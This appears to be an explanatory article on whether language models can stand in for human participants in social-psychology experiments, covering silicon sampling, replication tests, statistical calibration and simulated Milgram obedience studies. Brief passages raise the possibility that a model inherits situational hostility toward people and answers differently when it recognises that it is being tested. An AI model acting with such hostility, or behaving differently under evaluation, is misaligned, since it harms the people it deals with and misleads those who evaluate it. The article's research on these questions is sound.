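# Can Language Models Stand In for Human Subjects in Social-Psychology Experiments?

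## What does it mean to use a language model as an experimental subject?

Since 2022, researchers in psychology, economics and political science have run experiments in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes the place of human participants. The researcher describes the experimental situation in text, gives it to the model and records the reply as if it came from a person. Each run counts as one simulated participant, so a hundred runs, perhaps each using a different name, make a sample that can be compared with results from a hundred people. This costs far less than recruiting and paying people. It also allows studies that would be unethical with people, such as psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks.

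Some researchers run experiments on language models to learn about people, using the model as a cheap substitute for human participants, while others want to learn about the model itself. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that a claim about people requires proof that the model's answers correspond to human ones, whereas in a study of AI behaviour, a departure from the human result is as informative as a match.

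### How a language model produces an answer

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Formally, it is a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), over words or pieces of words. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". To write a text, the program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The same opening can therefore lead to many different continuations, which is how one model can supply many simulated participants.

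Developers build language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it is good at predicting how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. The result is a base model, which will continue any text in the same manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. In one of their examples, a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda hopes her former colleague David will recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job and gives her a lukewarm reference.

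The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce helpful and accurate replies. This produces the default character that chatbot users meet. Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, think of this character as a refined version of one of the many that the model learned to write during pretraining. They are unsure how complete that account is.

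This matters for AI risk because a system that learned from human writing might inherit situational enmity as well as kindness. Situational enmity is the hostility that orders, group rivalry, unfairness or threat can bring out in people with no lasting tendency to it. If the system inherits it, its default character might become hostile to people in circumstances that its developers never tested.

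Post-training also changes the spread of answers a model gives when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number between 1 and 100. It returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. They then gave it opinion-survey questions together with a persona, a short description of a respondent with details such as race, age and party, and repeated each combination 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, the answer never changed. Models from three other families spread their answers less faithfully after post-training than their base versions did. GPT-4o described the spread of survey answers more accurately than it reproduced it through repeated sampling. When the researchers asked for the whole distribution in a single call, the gap to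 the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match.

It is unclear what a simulated participant is a sample of. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says that researchers can treat the model as a single representative agent that gives the population's most common answer, or treat each answer as a random draw from that population. Reporting how many of a hundred simulated participants obeyed an order makes sense only under the second reading, and the results of Jang and colleagues count against that reading, at least for assistants of GPT-4o's generation.

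### Where the practice came from

The practice began with surveys. Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white.") for real respondents to large American surveys, including the national election studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They then had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continue each backstory with an answer. They called this method silicon sampling.

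People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model's unprompted answers lean towards the views of the people who wrote its training text. Backstories are used to correct this bias. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the overall share of votes is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), summed over all backstories. Silicon sampling takes P(B) from a representative survey and uses the model only to estimate P(V | B). Its accuracy then depends on how closely those estimates match the votes of real people with the same backstories, a quality that Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity. In one of their tests, GPT-3 and real respondents each wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Hired judges guessed that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

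At about the same time, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated behaviour rather than opinions in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They expected behaviour to be harder to simulate because people's actions sometimes contradict their answers to questions. Their models reproduced the human pattern in three classic studies, including Milgram's, but not in a fourth, where their answers were too accurate.

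In July 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. They called this "just one anecdote" and thought models would probably never fully replace people, partly because any one model can act as only a single participant. Kurt Gray, a co-author, said more bluntly in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that a model is "literally just an AI system and not the people we are trying to study". Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in various ways.

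GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations behind the models of late 2026, and the procedure has had to change too. When Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) reran the shock experiment on newer models in *Assessing Social Alignment*, they could no longer get the word probabilities that Aher and colleagues had used, so they changed the method. They also dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept apologizing that it could not pretend. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that survey samples from even the newer GPT-5.4 still diverge meaningfully from human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes little consensus on what it takes to show that a simulated study is valid. Aher and colleagues' method is still the clearest example of the parts of such a study.

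### The Turing Experiment, step by step

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to convince a judge that it is a person. Passing reveals little about which human behaviours the machine can imitate and which it distorts. Aher and colleagues therefore proposed the Turing Experiment, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants in a particular study and researchers compare the results with those from human participants.

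Some of the model's inputs describe the participants, in this case only by a title and a surname. The researchers took 100 surnames from each of five racial groups in US census data and paired each with both "Mr." and "Ms.", which gave them 1,000 names. Other inputs set the experimental condition. In the ultimatum game, the condition is the size of the offer. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

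A program then inserts the inputs into a prompt, the text that the model continues. For the ultimatum game, the prompt explains the rules, states that Mr. Wagner has offered Ms. Huang $4, and stops where the next word should be "accept" or "reject". The researcher can read the model's probabilities for those two words directly, without running the prompt thousands of times. Some probability always falls on other words, so the researcher rescales the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1. If s is the prompt and c₁ to cₖ are the valid answers, then Z = Σ p(cⱼ | s) is the share of probability that falls on valid answers, and the simulated proportion giving answer i is p(cᵢ | s) / Z. For example, if a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.57 and "reject" 0.38, then Z is 0.95 and the simulated acceptance rate is 0.57 / 0.95, or 60%.

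The output is a record of one simulated session. In the ultimatum game, the record is the prompt plus one word. The shock experiment needs a loop, in which the program describes the current voltage and what the "learner" (the supposed victim) is doing, adds the participant's name, and lets the model write what the participant does next. Two more prompts then have the same model classify the sentence it wrote by whether the participant ended the session and whether the participant gave the shock. After a refusal, the program inserts one of the experimenter's stock orders to continue and tries the stage again, up to four times.

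Z, which Aher and colleagues named the validity rate, also serves as a safeguard. Models of that time were very sensitive to wording, and rewording a prompt until the result looks human shows nothing. Aher and colleagues therefore reworded prompts only to raise the validity rate, and tested the hypothesis once that rate was close to 1. For four of their models it ended up between 88% and 99.5%. A high rate shows only that the answers have the right form. The safeguard also does not cover the free text of the shock experiment. In the first pilot, the models unexpectedly kept writing that the participant had ended the session, so the researchers added the check for termination. That was sensible, but it meant changing the procedure after seeing how the simulated participants behaved.

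The hardest requirement for a Turing Experiment to meet is that it be "zero-shot", meaning that neither the procedure nor the model's training data contains results from the experiment in question. A model trained or prompted with those results may just repeat them. Nobody using a commercial model can guarantee that the requirement is met. Such models have trained on most published social science, according to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), and memorised results can make a brittle simulation look robust. Aher and colleagues assumed that Milgram's study was in their models' training data, so they wrote a new scenario with the same structure, in which the participant must briefly submerge a drowsy driver in water to wake her. The worry has grown since, because some newer models also search the web, as Miller (2025) notes in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, and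 because some classic effects appeared in the tests of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) only when the prompt named the experiment.

### Four ways of putting an experiment to a model

Aher and colleagues chose to write about their participants in the third person, but other researchers choose differently. For example, at one point in the shock experiment, the learner has stopped answering and is pounding on the wall, and the experimenter wants the participant to give a 315-volt shock. A researcher could present this moment to a model in any of these wordings.

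| Way of asking | Wording |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | In an obedience study, the learner stops answering and pounds on the wall. The experimenter orders a shock of 315 volts. What percentage of participants give it? |
| Narration | The learner has stopped answering and is pounding on the wall. The experimenter orders Ms. Wagner to give 315 volts. Ms. Wagner … |
| Role-play | You are Ms. Wagner, a retired teacher who respects authority. The learner has stopped answering and is pounding on the wall. The experimenter orders you to give 315 volts. What do you do? |
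| Direct participation | You are operating the shock generator. The learner has stopped answering and is pounding on the wall. The experimenter orders you to give 315 volts. What do you do? |

In forecasting, a language model predicts how people behave. We can check its prediction about Milgram's experiment against his data, but a correct prediction could come either from having the study in its training data or from having a sound general picture of human obedience.

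In narration, the model predicts how a story about Ms. Wagner would plausibly continue. Zakazov and colleagues, who also kept to the third person, argue that this draws out the model's picture of how such a person would behave rather than a view about what is morally right. If so, narration is a decent source of evidence about how people behave. For the same reason, the shocks in the story are not the model's own actions.

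In role-play, the model answers in the first person as someone else, such as Ms. Wagner. Its answers mix what it has learned about people like her with any traits of its default character that come through, and a researcher cannot easily tell the two apart.

In direct participation, the model is given no human character to play, so the reply comes from the default character that users deal with. This is the only one of the four approaches meant to study the model's own behaviour. Even here, the reply may partly depend on whether the model recognises a famous experiment or that it is being tested.

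Published prompts often fit more than one of these categories. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), the most minimal prompt begins "You are a participant in a research study", which is close to direct participation. The next version adds the word "human", which gives the model a role. But in every version the models had to predict what a particular participant had chosen, which is forecasting.

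The wording of the prompt changes the results. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from an online forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Eight models judged the same replies to the same posts twice, once playing the person who had posted and once as an outside observer predicting that person's reaction. All eight were more resistant to persuasion as observers.

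*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports an even wider gap between forecasting and direct participation. Researchers described someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, then asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always answered that reporting is right. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the relationship was closer. When asked what they would do themselves, their answers stayed close to their moral judgments. These are only stated intentions, and a model that could actually report someone might act differently. But a researcher who used the models' predictions about people to infer what they would say about themselves would have been wrong about all six.

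## How often do models reproduce the results of published experiments?

An experiment in social psychology typically compares two groups of people whose situations differ in one respect. For example, one group might read an insulting message before answering a question, and the other a neutral one. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. To test a language model against a published experiment, researchers use the model to estimate this effect and compare the estimate with the effect measured in people.

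Several teams have now tested models on dozens or hundreds of published experiments at once. Models usually get the direction of an effect right and can tell strong treatments from weak ones. They estimate the size of an effect less reliably, and they often produce an effect where people showed none.

### Telling strong treatments from weak ones

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer (*Nature*, 2026), reports the best-known of these tests. According to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, the team collected 70 existing U.S. experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with the messages and survey questions from each experiment, and asked it to predict how those people would respond under each condition.

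The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 in a 2024 version of the study, where 1 would mean that the predictions were exactly proportional to the real effects. The published experiments might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also tested it on unpublished ones that could not have been, and the correlation was similarly high. The correlation was low for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, and for differences in how demographic groups respond to the same treatment. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters, and Bickley reports that combining the two kinds of forecast worked better than either alone.

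Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89 and the experts' at 0.87, but GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. In the *Nature* study, its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate strongly with the real results. Suppose a researcher tests five messages meant to improve people's opinion of a rival group, and they raise ratings by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on a 100-point scale. If a model predicted gains of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, the correlation would be perfect, even though every prediction was double the real effect.

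| Message | True effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 8 |

The correlation here is 0.93. The model identifies the best message and gets the order almost right, but its predictions average 4.4 points and the true average is 2. A charity relying on these predictions that would pay only for messages worth at least 5 points would buy C, D and E, although none of the five is that strong. It would also wrongly conclude that message A has an effect. Correlation doesn't measure these errors, because doubling every prediction or adding ten points to each leaves it unchanged.

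Halving the predictions would not correct every model, because models exaggerate by different factors. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found large differences within a single experiment. In the human version, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, and some of them also saw an AI-generated label assessing each headline. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2, a small Google model, and 16.8% for an even smaller Llama model from Meta. People also rated headlines that suited their own side about half a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than headlines that suited the other side. GPT-5.2 showed a gap close to that size, and the Llama model showed none.

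### Forecasting results that nobody had published yet

The largest recent test mostly avoids the problem that models may remember published results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used the preregistered plans for 36 economics papers whose results first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 turned these plans into specific questions, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. Six models answered from the plans alone, without web access, and Vivalt scored each model only on papers that came out after its training data ended.

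She measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual outcomes spread around the average, so that different studies could be compared. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Always guessing the average effect of the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The best-fit line between Astra's forecasts and the reported results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two rise by equal amounts. GPT-4, by contrast, exaggerated effects twofold.

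Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and the models gave wider ranges on questions where they made larger errors. A researcher could therefore use the width of the range to decide which forecasts to distrust.

Newer models are probably only part of the reason for these better results. Vivalt's models read each plan and predicted the average effect, much as an expert reviewer might, instead of simulating participants. The sample may also have been relatively easy to forecast. The plans produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching result in the finished paper, and 1,459 remained after her checks. Studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, as Vivalt acknowledges. Many effects in her sample were also small, so even a forecaster who always predicted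 zero would not have been far off. That forecaster's mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, would have been 0.040, compared with 0.021 for Astra.

### Simulated participants in scenario experiments

In the first version of *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 154 experiments from leading social science journals. In these experiments, people read a short description of a situation and answer questions about it. A later version covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

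An effect counted as replicated if it had the same direction as in the human study and was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Across the three models, 73% to 81% of main effects (the overall differences that single treatments make) replicated. The rate was 46% to 63% for interaction effects, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when an insult angers people more if it comes from a friend than from a stranger.

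The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones. In the first version, only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes compatible with its data, included the original study's effect size. The models also produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of the cases where the human study found none.

This last result severely limits what a researcher can learn from a successful simulation. In the first version, GPT-4 replicated 76% of the main effects that people had shown and produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that people had not shown. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, so a significant effect in GPT-4's answers was almost no evidence that people would show the effect too. The 76% includes only effects in the right direction, so the proper ratio is somewhat higher. Some of the human null results may be mistaken, since many psychology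 studies are too small to detect a real effect, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases.

A more likely cause is that simulated participants resemble one another too closely. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites several comparisons in which models' answers varied less than people's. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

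d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Suppose an insult raises people's average anger by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25. Then d is 5 / 25, or 0.2. If a model reproduces the 5-point increase exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of only 10, d is 0.5, which makes the effect look two and a half times as large.

The same thing creates false positives. With n participants in each group, the usual test statistic is t = d√(n/2), and a result counts as significant when t is above about 2. With 100 per group, t is 1.4 in the human study, which is not significant, and 3.5 in the simulated one, which clearly is. Simulated participants also cost little, and with thousands of them even a tiny quirk of the model will produce a significant result.

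### Published results as a yardstick

A model's replication rate means little unless we know how often the same findings replicate with new people. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) examined replication studies across the social and behavioural sciences using 13 measures of success, which gave replication rates from 29% to 75%, with a median of 49%. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Journals tend to publish studies that found an effect, and those studies are more likely to have overestimated it.

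This makes the rates of 73% to 81% that Cui and colleagues found look less reassuring. The two projects drew on different studies, so their rates are not directly comparable. But if a model agrees with published findings more often than new participants would, it may be reproducing the literature, or the common sense that led researchers to expect those findings. If published effects are already too large, a model that exaggerates them is even further from how people behave.

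In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier are comparing models with replications instead. They plan to cover Many Labs 2, in psychology, and the Management Science Replication Project, both of which repeated published studies with new participants. Their pilot results cover only Many Labs 2. They ran the models with and without personas, some of which included personality traits as well as demographics.

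With personas, the models' results agreed with the Many Labs 2 replications in 37.5% of studies, compared with 7.7% without personas. Models with personas matched 55.6% of the findings that had replicated with new people, but only 14.3% of those that had failed to replicate. This difficulty in reproducing the absence of an effect fits the false positives of Cui and colleagues. The number of studies is small, though. The overall percentages are what 6 of 16 studies and 1 of 13 would give, so a single study can shift them by six points or more.

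In an older test, GPT-3.5 also reproduced the results of 37.5% of the studies analysed, or three out of eight. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tried to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2. They could not analyse the other six because the simulated participants gave nearly identical answers, as if the questions had one correct answer.

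### Trusting a model in a new experiment

Researchers need a simulation only when they don't already have the human result, so they have to decide whether a good match in old experiments justifies trusting a simulation of a new one. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, by Hullman, Broska, Sun and Shaw, describes two ways of making that decision.

The first is heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting and then treat the two as interchangeable in a related setting. Their evidence may be that effects go in the same direction, that answers are distributed similarly, or that judges cannot tell the model's answers from human ones. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploring ideas but argue that it cannot rule out systematic errors in the new setting. The match may not carry over if the old experiments were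 in the model's training data and the new one is not. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies had compared models with human forecasters on new scenarios.

A model whose answers are mostly accurate can still give wrong estimates of effects. Suppose its predictions of how much people donate to charity are right on average, but $2 too high for Republicans and $2 too low for Democrats. Its estimate of the gap between the parties will be off by $4. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the regression estimate based on those labels was off by roughly 30%.

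Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same problem in a real experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They had three small language models predict each participant's answers from that person's profile. On a 100-point scale, the predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as those of ordinary regression models (23 to 24 points). But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.3 or 4.4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was just 0.10, so the language models were hardly more accurate about treatment effects in countries where they predicted individual answers well.

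Li and Ji then compared several prompts and kept the one that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no treatment, as a careful researcher would before running a new experiment. This prompt, which included examples from similar respondents, made the estimated treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate-friendly action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

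### Correcting the model with a few people

The alternative that Hullman and colleagues describe is statistical calibration. The researcher recruits a small number of people, has the model predict their answers as well, and uses the gap between the two to correct the model's predictions for a much larger number of cases. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

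Here f is the model's answer, X̃ⱼ is one of the N cases with only a model answer, Xᵢ is one of the n cases that also have a human answer, and Yᵢ is that human answer. The first term is the average model answer on many cases. The second is the average of the human answer minus the model's answer on a few cases.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an insult raises people's anger on a 100-point scale. She simulates 10,000 participants per condition and recruits 200 real people per condition.

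| | Insulted | Not insulted |
|---|---|---|
| Average model answer, 10,000 simulated participants | 62 | 40 |
| Average model answer for the 200 real people | 60 | 41 |
| Average human answer, same 200 people | 51 | 44 |
| Human-minus-model gap | −9 | +3 |
| Corrected average | 62 − 9 = 53 | 40 + 3 = 43 |

The estimated effect of the insult is 22 points using the model alone, 7 using the 400 people alone, and 10 after correction. The correction removes the model's exaggeration but still uses its predictions to adjust for differences between the sample and the wider population. From their profiles, the model predicted that the 200 insulted people would be slightly calmer than the wider population (60 against 62), so the correction raises their average by 2 points. For the people who were not insulted, it lowers the average by 1 point.

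The method does not require the model to be accurate. It requires the people in the small sample to come from the same population as the simulated cases, and enough of them to measure the gap reliably. A refinement called prediction-powered inference adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the model counts:

θ = human average − λ × (model average on the few − model average on the many)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 leaves the model out. In large samples, choosing the λ that gives the most precise estimate ensures that the result is at least as precise as it would be without the model, even if the model is poor.

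Adding model predictions to human data has so far improved precision only modestly. Hullman and colleagues report that a team including Broska added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. Another team gained up to 14% on two large social surveys.

The size of the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. For a simple average with the best λ, the model multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N). With ten model predictions per human answer (n/N = 0.1), a gain of 13% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35, far below the 0.85 that GPT-4 reached for treatment effects. Predicting the average response of hundreds of people is much easier than predicting one person's response, because individual differences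 average out.

Better predictions of individuals would make the correction more valuable. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. On studies the models had not seen, the best model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when different corrections improve precision, and comes with software that helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions. Even so, the people recruited to measure the gap between predictions and human answers may be enough to answer the research question on their own. *Large Language Models* (2024) treats the use of simulated participants as an estimation problem and concludes that they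 can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

Calibration requires at least some people to go through the new experiment, so it is impossible in hostility research when that would be unethical. Researchers who simulate a harsher version of Milgram's study, for example, have to rely on heuristic validation.

### Which studies match worst

Models do worst on some of the topics that matter most for situational enmity. Hullman and colleagues report that in the study by Cui and colleagues, the replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% when the experiments dealt with socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) describe a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with 78% accuracy overall, but did worse on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.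 One plausible cause is post-training, which discourages prejudiced replies and so may keep models from reproducing the prejudice that real participants show.

Behaviour is also harder to simulate than opinion. Li and Ji found larger errors for climate-friendly action than for belief in climate change or support for climate policy. Among real people, belief and action correlated at only 0.11, since many people who worry about the climate do little about it. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from a theory linking values to behaviour. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the treatments to argue against climate concern. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action moved in no consistent direction. The models seem to predict what people will do largely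 from what people think. A model with this fault would probably overestimate how many participants in an experiment on group hostility act on their resentment.

Models also have trouble with small effects. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that simulated bargaining, auctions and other social situations and got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

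Almost all of this evidence comes from models forecasting results or responding to written scenarios. Some of the human outcomes in Vivalt's test were real behavior, such as buying something in a shop, but the model only supplied a number. The runs without personas in Wong and Maier's pilot come closest to direct participation, and they agreed with the human replications least often. Even in those runs, the models only answered the same questions as the human participants.

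## Do models obey orders to harm as Milgram's participants did?

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is harder to simulate than a questionnaire because participants have to act many times in a row while an authority tells them to continue. Several teams have run versions of it on language models since 2022. In one study, 20% of sessions reached the strongest shock, and in another, 79% did. Much of that gap may come from how the researchers set up the model's role.

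### What Milgram did

Milgram recruited participants through newspaper advertisements for what he called a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each participant played a teacher, while an actor in another room played the learner. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to give him an electric shock and move up one switch on a panel of 30, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the teachers didn't know that. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after the 315-volt shock and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

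If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four standard prods in a fixed order. The first was "Please continue" and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported that 26 of the 40 participants went to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five participants stopped after 300, four after 315, and the other five at higher levels.

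Almost nobody had expected so much obedience. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Milgram described the study to 14 Yale psychology students beforehand and asked how many people would go to the end. Their average guess was 1.2%, and the highest was 3%. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes similar forecasts by psychiatrists for a version in which the learner demands to be freed at 150 volts. They thought most participants would stop there, 4% would reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand would go to the end. In that version, 25 of 40 did. According to Scientific American, Milgram himself had expected very few people to go all the way until most of the Yale students in his pilot studies did.

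The students knew the procedure but not the result, and their average guess of about 1% was too low by a factor of about 50. They were reasoning from a general picture of people, so a language model that forecasts that 65% of Milgram's participants will obey is more likely to be repeating a famous number than reasoning the same way.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, and obedience varied widely between them. A Macmillan psychology textbook reports that 93% complied in a version where the participant only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks. People obeyed most when the experimenter was nearby and seemed legitimate, the victim was far away, and nobody else refused. When participants could choose the voltage, very few gave the maximum, Scientific American reports, and most resisted when two fellow teachers refused to go on.

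The variations are therefore more informative than the 65% obedience rate in the standard version. A model that matched that rate but also gave the maximum shock when free to choose the shock level would not be behaving as people did.

### What the result shows about people

Milgram took his result as evidence that ordinary people will harm a stranger because an authority tells them to. Critics question whether the participants were following orders. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins draws on the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, who noted that the experimenter's fourth prod is the only direct order and that no participant continued after hearing it. That would be easier to explain if participants were cooperating with a scientist they trusted than if they were submitting to commands.

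In 2026, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy published a re-analysis of the audio recordings, which showed that obedient participants often broke the rules of the memory test, according to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026). Some read the next question aloud while the learner was protesting, which made the test pointless but let the shocks continue. The experimenter rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the supposedly scientific setting had broken down and that the shocks had become "illegitimate violence". Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, cite Kaposi and Sumeghy's finding that nearly half of the shock sequences given by fully obedient participants broke the procedure in some way.

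If the re-analysis is right, the usual measure, whether someone reached 450 volts, counts people as obedient even if they had stopped doing much of what the experimenter asked. Every language-model version of the experiment described below uses the same measure. In *Milgram and Beyond*, a project covering 210 recorded sessions, Kaposi also questions Milgram's interpretation of the sessions as a two-sided moral choice.

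None of this shows that the participants were hostile to the learner. They showed far more distress and reluctance than pleasure. The Open University describes widespread nervousness, obedient participants who sighed with relief or shook their heads in apparent regret, and three people who had uncontrollable seizures. The low voltages that people picked when the choice was theirs also suggest that they had no wish to hurt anyone. Talking over a man's protests could be callousness or an attempt to get an unbearable session over with, and it is hard to tell which from the recordings. So the experiment shows that a situation can lead ordinary people to do serious harm, but it is weaker evidence that a situation can make them hostile.

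### Stories about obedient teachers

Aher and colleagues ran the first version of Milgram's experiment on a language model, GPT-3. They had the model narrate the experiment, and 75 of the 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end.

Milgram's figure of 65% comes from only 40 people, so chance could easily explain the ten-point gap. The simulated participants who stopped also did so at about the same point as Milgram's. Of those 25, 23 stopped after the 300-volt level, when the learner had stopped answering.

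Aher and colleagues wrote the story about submerging a drowsy driver in case GPT-3 already knew Milgram's study. The split was the same, with 75 simulated participants continuing to the end and 25 stopping early. The stops clustered after the 20th submersion, when the driver stops driving and honks the horn, and after the 22nd, when the driver goes silent. GPT-3 was therefore not just reproducing the text of Milgram's paper. But the new story follows the old one step by step, so GPT-3 could have applied the original plot if it had learned it.

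In one complete record, the obedience was also repetitive. At stage after stage, GPT-3 wrote nearly the same sentence about a "Mr. Lopez" who shocks the learner and moves on to the next question, changing only the voltage. At 210 volts the learner answered correctly, yet GPT-3 wrote that Mr. Lopez kept increasing the shocks despite the learner's screams, which the program had never mentioned. Mr. Lopez disobeyed five times at 420 volts, which ended the session. Aher and colleagues thought the disobedience was arguably more surprising than the obedience, because GPT-3 broke explicit instructions in the prompt.

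Zakazov and colleagues used the same narrated design on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. In some versions, they described the teacher as extremely high or extremely low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, two of the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. They ran each version 50 times. Without a personality, DeepSeek-V3's teachers behaved much like Milgram's participants and rarely withdrew before the learner began pounding on the wall, while GPT-4o's and Llama's teachers withdrew earlier. For all three models, many more teachers stopped right after the pounding began.

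Personality affected the models' obedience differently from people's. In a human version of the experiment that Zakazov and colleagues cite, more agreeable and more conscientious people gave stronger shocks. In the models, conscientiousness made no significant difference, and more agreeable teachers gave weaker shocks. GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers all withdrew before 315 volts, while its least agreeable ones rarely withdrew. Rewording the introduction did not change the result.

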